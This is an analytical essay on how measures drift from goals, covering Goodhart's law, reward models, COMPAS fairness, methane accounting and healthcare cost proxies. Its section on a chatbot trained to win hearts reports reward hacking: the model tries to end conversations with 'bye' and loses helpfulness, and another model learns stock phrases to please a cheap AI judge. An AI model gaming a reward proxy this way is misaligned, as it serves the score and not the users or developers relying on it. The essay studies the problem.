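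*Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auctions for automated financial instructions, does impose that restriction. It describes two traders who pay a fee to the auction's operator and then make payments to each other that depend on two uncertain conditions. One trader thinks the first condition has a 75% chance of holding and the second a 25% chance, and the other thinks the reverse. However large the fee is, the payments can be set so that each trader expects to break even. The operator can then collect unlimited revenue from an arrangement that produces nothing. Sompolinsky and colleagues rule this out by capping the revenue at the value the auction could create under beliefs within the traders' own range. They also count the operator's gain, because competition may leave the traders with none.

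The No-Betting test doesn't rule out the cynics' and sentimentalists' bridge, because when everyone has the same beliefs, the test is the same as the ordinary Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept this kind of result because they think tastes can't be wrong, and so regard trade based on different tastes as desirable. That is reasonable when Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple and each eats what they prefer, but less convincing when both groups have to live with the same bridge or a whole district has to use the same metric. The test can show that two groups are betting against each other, but not that they value the same known effects for incompatible reasons.

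Recent results suggest that small changes to the assumptions, such as no longer requiring everyone to have exact probabilities, won't remove the problem. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. If their values are diverse enough, a planner who follows the full Pareto principle still has to ignore at least one person, unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible. Even a slight difference between people's most plausible beliefs can force the planner to ignore someone.

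Sharing the same range of beliefs doesn't always help either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which both value at 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one situation, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in another. Both think the probability of the first situation could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform would be better for Ann at the high end of that range and better for Bob at the low end.

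If society has to respect this shared refusal, it can't say that the status quo is at least as good either. Yet the reform's average value to the two of them is −20 in both situations. Kurata and Nakamura fix this by having society respect such refusals only when people rank the relevant outcomes the same way, which excludes the conflicts of values that cause the problem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) shows that the same rule is easier to satisfy when people all know the probabilities and are unsure only of their own values. For each combination of value functions that individuals find plausible, society must keep at least one weighted sum of those functions.

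### The defence from consent

Someone who thinks consent matters most may feel that the observer has no right to ask for reasons. Nehring describes the traditional view in economics as holding that agreement on an outcome is enough, whether or not people agree on the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also defends agreement without shared reasons, as a way for people who disagree deeply to live and act together.

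Much of this is compatible with the case against the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Mongin likewise separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty. Voters might unanimously elect a president for strategic reasons even though many preferred someone else. The election would be legitimate, but it wouldn't show that everyone thought the winner was the best candidate. Similarly, a school board's vote can authorise a metric without showing that the metric is good for children.

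Consent also justifies less when other people bear the consequences. Nehring argues that unanimity has great force when people are deciding about their own interests, but little when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. A school board is more like the judges, because its decisions affect pupils, who don't vote. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler similarly find the case for restricting financial bets strongest when institutions are managing other people's money.

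Consent is also worth more when people know what the others expect. If each half of the reading board learned that the other was just as sure of winning, one half might reconsider before the vote. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already had that chance and still disagree. A board that doesn't discuss its members' expectations may not discover the disagreement until the first scores arrive, when the losing side has a reason to ask for a different metric.

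## When the score improves and the goal does not

The first scores may please both sides of the board. Schools under pressure to raise a number often find a way to do so, and the board then has to work out what else has changed.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law from the later paraphrase "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly warned that the more social statistics count in decisions, the more reason people have to corrupt them. Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's version explains how a measure stops reflecting the goal, and the right remedy depends on the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes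 four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four ways for a measure and a goal to part

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Anyone who selects the highest scores also selects good luck, because the measure is the goal plus some noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a district pays a bonus to the teachers whose classes gained most. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the spread of ratings, teachers rated 10 points above average are, on average, only 5 points above average in skill. The bonus hasn't made anyone teach worse, and the top-rated teachers are still the most likely to be the most skilled. But the district will be disappointed next year, when their ratings fall back toward the average.

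In extremal Goodhart, pressure to improve a measure pushes people beyond the range in which anyone has observed that measure. Among schools that set up to an hour of homework a night, more homework may go with higher scores and better-educated children. A school that sets five hours may get high scores from children who are too tired to learn much else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A district can use past years to estimate the noise in its ratings, but its records of schools that set up to an hour of homework don't show what happens at five hours.

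Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Students will then ask more questions, but if curiosity led the earlier students both to ask and to learn, the extra questions won't make anyone more curious, and they may use up time the class needs for learning.

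Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. For example, a teacher whose job depends on test results may change pupils' answers after the test. The district's analysis of how scores relate to learning could have been correct until then.

In all four mechanisms, there is one goal and the measure misses it. Manheim adds a case in which the goal itself is "unknown, incoherent, or conflicting", such as when a committee's members have different values. There may then be no metric that correlates positively with everything the members want. Schools are a likely example, since people want them to prepare pupils for jobs, make them curious, give them satisfying lives and turn them into informed citizens. Manheim thinks a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing, and recommends structured discussion and, where necessary, a compromise everyone finds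 acceptable.

Confusion about a goal should be treated separately from conflict between goals. A confused school board member can think harder about what schools are for. But if each member has a clear goal and the goals differ, only the board as a whole is incoherent, and whether the score has stopped tracking the goal depends on which member's goal is meant.

### Ten free hours

Imagine a school with ten free hours a week. It spends $t$ hours teaching skills that the test covers, $s$ hours on skills that the test mostly misses, and $d$ hours drilling pupils in the format of the test. It wastes the rest. Its average score is

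$$\text{score} = 50 + 4t + s + 5d$$

Group A on the school board cares mainly about the tested skills, so it values the timetable at $4t + s$. Group B cares mainly about the untested skills, so it values the timetable at $t + 4s$. Neither group values drill.

| Hours ($t$, $s$, $d$) | Hours wasted | Score | Value to group A | Value to group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 6 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
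| (5, 5, 0) | 0 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The school first raises its score from 60 to 75 by using hours it had been wasting. Both groups gain, each going from 10 to 25.

It then moves five hours from untested skills to tested ones, and the score rises by another 15 points. Group A gains 15 and group B loses 15. This is a contested gain, in which the proxy improves and one party's goal advances while another's is set back. Group B is now back where it started, although the score has risen by 30 in total.

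Finally, the school gives all ten hours to drill. It reaches its highest score, but both groups get nothing. This is a proxy failure, in which the proxy improves while the goal gets worse by every party's own standard.

An observer who sees only the scores can't tell these changes apart, and the shared gain and the contested gain are even the same size. The changes could also come in a different order. Drill adds more points per hour than anything else, so a more cynical school would have spent its six wasted hours on drill first. That school would also score 90, but both groups would still be at 10.

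Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more general version of this problem, in which resources are limited and a machine maximises a score that leaves out some of the things a person cares about. In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Community well-being is the hardest of the four to measure. The total value to the designers rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, everything the score omits will be at its lowest possible level.

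*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, identifies conditions under which a proxy can fail catastrophically even when it covers every attribute that people care about. The imaginary school's test gives untested skills only a quarter of the credit it gives tested ones, so the school still stops teaching the untested skills as it raises its score to 90.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has only one person, who can weigh a loss of diversity against a gain in revenue. When different people care about different attributes, there may be no one who can weigh the losses against the gains, and the loss falls on whoever cared most about the neglected attributes.

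### What a better test can and cannot fix

Suppose the district redesigns the test so that drill no longer helps. The score becomes $50 + 4t + s$, and the school can score at most 90, by spending all ten hours on tested skills. This removes the proxy failure, and both groups should welcome the new test because neither wanted children to spend time on drill.

But the contested gain remains. Apart from the constant 50, the new score is identical to group A's values, so by group A's standard it is a perfect proxy. Group B still gets 10 when the school maximises it. If the district used group B's weights instead, so that the score was $50 + t + 4s$, the school would spend all ten hours on untested skills, group B would get 40 and group A would get 10.

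The district could try to be neutral by giving both kinds of skill a weight of 2.5. Every timetable that uses all ten hours for teaching would then score 75. The test would still discourage waste and drill, but it would not help the school to choose between skills. In each of these timetables, the two groups' values add up to 50, and moving an hour from one kind of skill to the other takes 3 from one group and gives 3 to the other. Five hours of each might be a sensible compromise, but the board would have to agree to it and could not discover it by improving the test.

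Stopping early runs into the same difficulty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for ending an AI system's training before further pursuit of the proxy starts to harm the true goal. If the school stopped at 75, it would avoid every loss to group B, but group A would want to know why it had to give up another 15.

### Why the dispute stays hidden at first

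Karwowski and colleagues also explain geometrically why optimizing a proxy tends to help the goal before it hurts it. They represent everything the system could do as a solid with flat faces, in which each point is one way of behaving. Inside the solid, the system can move in whatever direction raises the proxy. If the directions of the proxy and the goal are less than a right angle apart, the goal will almost always rise too. Once the system reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the movement that raises the proxy may lower the goal.

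While the school still has wasted hours to put to use, it can teach more of everything, so people with quite different goals will all see improvement. That improvement will also look like good evidence for the metric. Group B could check the rise from 60 to 75 against its own standard and find that results by that standard rose point for point with the score. A member who proposed a debate about the purpose of schooling at that moment would seem to be causing needless conflict.

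A word can also conceal disagreement. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander (2018) imagines two people who agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea but disagree about whether it is happier than Finland, because one gives more weight to positive emotion and the other to how people rate their own lives. Alexander expects such disagreements mainly in extreme cases.

A blog post, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that some parts of happiness conflict in ordinary lives and not only in extreme ones, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. It describes meaning and positive emotion as perfectly negatively correlated, which seems much too strong, but the objection does show that early agreement depends on some slack. In a well-run school that wastes no hours, people would dispute whether a higher score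 was an improvement in the first year, and the board would probably notice sooner. In a school with plenty of slack, the dispute may appear only after jobs and budgets have come to depend on the score.

### A chatbot trained to win hearts

Developers often train AI systems against a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to give each answer a single score, even where the people judging disagree. An experiment at Meta shows what can happen when a well-tested reward model becomes a target. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart.

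Meta had good reasons to trust the reward model. New users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Meta also tested the model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which it had trained directly to win hearts. The model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

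Han and colleagues then trained three versions of one language model. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
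|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model, trained on expert annotators' comparisons of answers. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while the models maintained helpfulness and safety. That fairly describes the version with a weight of 0.1, but it is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

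Part of this looks like a contested gain. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who wanted warm company may well have preferred the change, while those who wanted thorough answers probably got a worse chatbot. Han and colleagues think such trade-offs are unavoidable when the total amount of optimisation is fixed, much as the school can't add an hour of one subject without taking it from another.

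The goodbyes look more like a proxy failure. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. This probably served no one's goals. It is also causal Goodhart, because saying goodbye doesn't make the preceding conversation better.

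These labels are only an interpretation of the results. Han and colleagues did not ask users what they wanted from the chatbot, and the helpfulness score is itself a proxy, so the experiment can't show how many people gained or lost by their own standards.

Another experiment shows a decline more clearly, along with a partial repair. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using an inexpensive AI judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the inexpensive judge kept rising to 72%. When they trained the model on science questions instead, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

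Yang and colleagues suspected that the model was learning stock phrases and layouts that satisfied the same criteria every time, so they left out a random selection of the criteria at each step. Leaving out about half of them raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The scores still declined from their peaks, but by less. A better proxy can reduce this kind of problem, but the design could not have revealed a change that is an improvement by one standard of quality and not by another, because the stronger judge applied only one standard.

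### When a tested proxy is good enough

Many imperfect proxies do no harm. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used small simulated worlds with randomly generated goals and proxies, the true goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure can't be used to estimate how often tests mislead a school district, but it is evidence against the idea that optimizing an imperfect measure always backfires. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how developers evaluate language models, likewise treats a gap between proxy and target as something to measure rather than assume.

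The harm a proxy does depends largely on the kind of error it contains. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. A test that gives every pupil ten extra points is inaccurate, but it still ranks them correctly. Random error may also do little damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, the schools at the top of a league table will be mostly good ones if luck moves averages by two or three points, but mostly cheats if a few schools can add forty points by obtaining the paper in advance.

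It also matters how hard people push. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a way to forecast the benefit of a proxy before anyone optimises it. Several people rate a sample of items, such as summaries or translations, and the analyst compares their ratings with the proxy's scores. The forecast is

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

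Here $d$ measures how far selection by the proxy has shifted the mix of items from the original one. $A$ depends on how closely the proxy follows human ratings on average, and $B$ shows how the gain changes as selection becomes stronger. Suppose $A$ is 1 and $B$ is −1. The forecast gain is 0.09 when $d$ is 0.01 and 0.21 when $d$ is 0.09, so a shift nine times as large slightly more than doubles the gain. A forecast from $A$ alone would be 0.30 when $d$ is 0.09.

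On several sets of human ratings, the forecasts with both terms were more accurate than those with $A$ alone. So even a high average correlation is not enough to show how much a proxy will help. Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a $d$ of 0.10, which for bell-shaped scores means raising the average proxy score by less than half a standard deviation. When they trained a model, the gain was about half what their idealised calculation gave for the same shift.

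Their method also treats a combined human rating as the goal, which is risky when the raters want different things. In the ten-hour school, the average of the two groups' values runs 10, 25, 25, 0. An analyst who validated the test against that average would see the benefit level off between scores of 75 and 90, and might conclude that the extra effort was harmless, even though group A gained 15 and group B lost 15.

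A tested proxy is therefore a reasonable guide if large errors are rare, the people it measures can't easily manipulate it, and nobody pushes it far beyond the tested range. Where people may have different goals, the proxy also has to be checked against each group's standard separately. If the school had done that when the score reached 90, it would have found that the score perfectly matched what group A wanted, but that group B had lost 15 since it was 75.

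## Value disputes inside public measures: reoffending scores and greenhouse gases

Many American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The software company Northpointe calculated it from 137 questions about such things as the defendant's criminal record, family and friends, none of them about race. In 2016 a news organisation called the score biased and Northpointe called it fair, each using a different standard.

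People adopted scores like this one for different reasons. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reports that some supporters hoped to send fewer people to prison. A judge in Napa County, California, used risk assessments to avoid filling treatment programmes with people who didn't need them. Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan testified that he had wanted to reduce crime and had at first hoped to stay away from the courts. He was testifying in the appeal of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge imposed two years in state prison after seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores. After hearing Brennan's testimony, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months.

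More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores for pretrial decisions, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. New Jersey brought in the scores to reduce its reliance on cash bail, and pretrial detention there has since fallen by 67%, though the effect of the scores is hard to separate from that of other reforms. California's voters rejected a similar proposal after campaigners warned that the scores were inaccurate and biased.

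### Two ways to count the errors

ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Following Northpointe's guide for practitioners, it counted a defendant as having reoffended if police made a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 and above as "higher risk", because the same guide remarks that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

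| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more often rated lower risk. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where the figures are close, and said the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that reoffending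 rates were also close at individual scores. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe used different denominators. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people flagged by COMPAS reoffended. The two rates are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in its reply to Northpointe when it wrote that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified. By ProPublica's own counts, 37% of higher-risk black defendants and 41% of higher-risk white defendants did not reoffend.

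ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that the disparity grows if the cut-off is raised from 5, which some critics thought too low, to 8. At the higher cut-off, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged as likely to reoffend.

The data had a more serious fault, which went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. It wrongly kept 998 reoffenders who should also have been dropped. Without them, the overall rate of reoffending falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false-alarm rates don't change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, and the miss rates hardly change. The share of warnings that proved correct does fall, from 61% to about 52% for all defendants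 together if the error rates stay as they were. Barenstein's correction therefore doesn't overturn ProPublica's main finding, but it makes COMPAS look less useful to a judge than either side supposed.

### Why both standards cannot hold

The two standards conflict for a reason that has little to do with how Northpointe built its score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set it out with four quantities, each of which describes a single group of defendants:

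- $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- $\text{PPV}$, the positive predictive value, is the share of those flagged as higher risk who reoffend.
- $\text{FNR}$, the false-negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the score fails to flag.
- $\text{FPR}$, the false-positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the score flags anyway.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the score correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. Correct and false warnings come in the ratio $\text{PPV}$ to $1-\text{PPV}$, so the number of false warnings is

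$$pN(1-\text{FNR}) \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

All of these fall on the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend. Dividing by that number gives Chouldechova's equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those a score flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the score misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, half the people reoffend. The score flags 300 of those 500, and since they make up 60% of everyone it flags, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, a quarter reoffend. The score flags 150 of those 250, along with 100 of the 750 who do not reoffend, or about 13%. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to get a false alarm in the first group, even though a warning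 is equally reliable in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

If base rates differ between groups, PPV, FNR and FPR can all be equal across groups only if the score gives no false alarms. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that take many values. Kleinberg told ProPublica that the team had at first hoped to fix the problem. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of researchers, working separately, concluded that it could not be fixed.

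In Broward County the miss rates also differed, which widened the gap in false alarms. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did of black reoffenders, and the equation's other inputs for white defendants had stayed the same, their false-alarm rate would have been about 32%. That is closer to the 45% for black defendants, but still well below it.

A court can therefore choose which inequality to accept, but it can't avoid all of them. If it kept warnings equally reliable and lowered the false-alarm rate for black defendants to the white level, Chouldechova calculated that the score would have to miss around 70% of black reoffenders. Or it could set a higher cut-off for black defendants. When she rearranged the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups, warnings about black defendants became correct 69% of the time, while those about white defendants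 stayed at 59%. But a white defendant may then get a warning when an equally risky black defendant does not, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard as a violation of equal treatment.

How much the difference in error rates matters depends on what happens to people labelled higher-risk. Suppose a higher-risk label means a year in jail and a low-risk label means no jail time. At ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 months, and comparable white defendants 2.8 months. If the label instead leads to a place in a treatment programme, a false alarm may help the person who receives it, and the group with more false alarms may have less reason to complain.

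### How far the dispute is about values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe were applying different values, not measuring the same thing in different ways. On their account, Northpointe's standard expresses the view that a score should mean the same whoever receives it, while ProPublica's expresses the view that both groups should suffer comparable errors. They object that the mathematics hides the choice between these values from the people that choice affects most.

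We can test Jacobs and Wallach's claim by removing the disputed words, as Chalmers would. Without the words "fair" and "biased", ProPublica and Northpointe could still both have accepted the table of results. Northpointe did not deny that false alarms were more common among black defendants. It said that an unbiased scoring rule should be expected to produce this pattern when the groups have different distributions of scores. ProPublica and Northpointe would still have disagreed about whether a court should accept the pattern, so Jacobs and Wallach seem to be right so far.

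The two standards can also conflict within one person's values. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a rule equitable if it failed Northpointe's standard, but they also thought that courts had an obligation to do something about ProPublica's findings. The mathematics partly disguised this conflict of values, but it also helped clarify it. Before the proofs, a reasonable person could have asked Northpointe to meet both standards and blamed poor engineering when it failed. The proofs showed that one standard had to be given up, though they didn't determine which.

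A larger problem for the claim is that "reoffended" has so far meant that police made a new arrest. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust arrests as a measure of reoffending: many crimes go undetected, enforcement is heavier in some places than others, and police arrest members of some groups more often even when crime rates are the same. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

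This matters because the conflict depends on base rates. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, but police catch every reoffender in the first group and only half of those in the second. Arrest records will then show base rates of 50% and 25%, as in the example above. The score flags twice as many people in the first group, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. With records of actual crimes, the base rates would be equal and the equation would allow a score to meet both standards, so the dispute would turn out to be largely about measurement.

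Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that biased arrests distort records of reoffending. They report survey data in which black Americans made up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. In the COMPAS data, they estimate a gap of 12 to 19 percentage points in recorded reoffending between black defendants and otherwise similar white defendants, which they attribute to bias in arrests. If they are right, adjusting the score to treat the groups more equally could make it better at predicting real crime, and the supposed loss of accuracy from making the score fairer would be partly due to bad data.

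They make a good case that rearrest is a distorted measure, but a weaker one that the distortion explains the whole gap. They treat the similarity between their estimate and an earlier one for pretrial detention as a strong indication, not proof, and they acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. So part of the argument over COMPAS is a disagreement about facts that nobody can currently settle.

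Even perfect records would not settle the dispute over values, because the same conflict arises between any two groups that reoffend at different rates. In Broward County, 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women with one. By Northpointe's own standard, the score was unfair to women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

Even perfect records would not show which crimes ought to count. ProPublica's figures include people arrested for driving with an expired licence. Only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think judges deciding on bail or parole are supposed to ask about violence. Someone who wants to prevent all lawbreaking would disagree.

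Jacobs and Wallach are therefore right about the part of the dispute that remained once both sides had seen the figures, but they leave out how much also depended on what the figures measured. A court that recognises the conflict of values can respond to it without resolving it in the abstract. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest making false alarms less harmful, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores, which in practice left Northpointe's standard in place.

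### Methane and the hundred-year horizon

In greenhouse-gas accounting, the value choice is easier to find, because much of it sits in one number of years. Methane traps far more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide, but it breaks down in the atmosphere after about 12 years on average, while a good part of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. A government that can afford either a project to cut methane or one to cut carbon dioxide needs some way to compare them. As Oeko-Institut's *Metrics for methane emissions* explains, this is why emission metrics exist. The most common is the global warming potential, or GWP, which converts a tonne of any gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For methane it is

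$$\text{GWP}(H) = \frac{\text{AGWP}_{\text{methane}}(H)}{\text{AGWP}_{\text{CO}_2}(H)}$$

$\text{AGWP}(H)$ is the total warming effect of one kilogram of a gas over the $H$ years after its release, where $H$ is the horizon. In the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a tonne of methane from fossil sources counts as 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 82.5 tonnes over 20 years. Methane's factor falls as the horizon lengthens because methane does most of its warming in the first two decades, while carbon dioxide keeps adding to its total.

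Imagine a utility that could replace a coal plant with a gas plant. The switch would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 5,000 tonnes a year, but 100 tonnes more methane would leak from wells and pipes.

| Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per year | 100-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide avoided | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Methane added | +2,980 | +8,250 |
| Net change | −2,020 | +3,250 |

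The new plant counts as a cut in emissions over 100 years but as an increase over 20. The result changes sign when the factor passes 50.

Two people can disagree about this plant while agreeing on every fact. How much heat each gas traps, how long it lasts and how oceans and forests respond are questions of physics, and scientists can improve their answers. Choosing a horizon means deciding how much warming at different dates should count. A GWP gives equal weight to every year up to the horizon and none to later years. Someone most concerned about heatwaves and crop failures in the next two decades has reason to choose 20 years, while someone more concerned about people living in 2120 has reason to choose 100 years or more, since most of the methane will have gone by then but much of the carbon dioxide will remain.

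Beliefs can also affect the choice. A person may prefer a 20-year horizon because they believe rapid warming could soon push an ice sheet past the point of recovery, and evidence against that belief should change their mind. It would not change the mind of someone who prefers 20 years simply because they give more weight to people alive now.

Some choices between methane factors don't involve values. The IPCC's assessment also gives a 100-year factor of 27.0 for non-fossil methane, and the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* says that picking the right one is harder than most people realise. The higher factor, 29.8, includes the carbon dioxide that fossil methane turns into when it breaks down. In an IPCC example, a source uses 1,000 tonnes of fossil carbon, and 20 tonnes of that carbon escape as 26.7 tonnes of methane. An accountant can count all 1,000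 tonnes as carbon dioxide and use 27.0 for the methane, or count 980 tonnes as carbon dioxide and use 29.8. Both methods give 4,388 tonnes. The rule is to avoid counting the same carbon twice, and anyone who understands it can apply it, whatever they think about future generations.

Scientists have also revised methane's 100-year factor, which was 21 in the IPCC's 1995 assessment, partly because they now include how warming from methane affects the carbon cycle. But these revisions together changed the factor much less than switching to a 20-year horizon would.

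The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, presented time horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and attached no special significance to any of them. Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and gave no reason in their decision. They may have chosen it because it was the middle option. The IPCC later wrote that no scientific argument favoured 100 years over other horizons, and called the choice a value judgement. By then many countries had used the 100-year horizon to calculate their inventories and targets, so a new one would have changed what they had promised. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules kept it. The IPCC still publishes the alternatives, and its *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021) includes all three horizons, along with metrics based on temperature.

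Governments needed a common unit, and they could agree on one without agreeing about how much the next twenty years matter compared with the following eighty. This disagreement seldom shows while a country is cutting both gases, but it does when someone proposes accepting more of one in return for less of the other. If the utility builds its gas plant, the official total will fall, but the climate will be worse off by the standard of someone who cares mainly about the next two decades. A total given in "carbon dioxide equivalent" does not show that people dispute whether such a fall is a gain.

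### When cost stood in for need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The stated aim was to enrol those with the greatest need for care. Jacobs and Wallach recount that many of the models instead predicted the cost of a patient's care, and that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of them in 2019. Only 18% of the patients it selected were black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

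Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and has bills of $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and has bills of $6,000. Even if a model predicts both sums correctly, a programme that takes only patients above $8,000 will turn the second one away. Obermeyer and colleagues found that this happened more often to black patients, whose past costs had been lower at the same level of need.

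The company that made the software repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that considered patients' health as well as their costs, which greatly reduced the problem. Northpointe had accepted that its false alarms were unequal but denied that this made its score biased. The health-care company could not make the same defence, because it and its critics both wanted the programme to reach the sickest patients, and cost was only a stand-in for sickness. The case was much closer to a proxy failure than to a contested gain, and evidence was enough to settle it.

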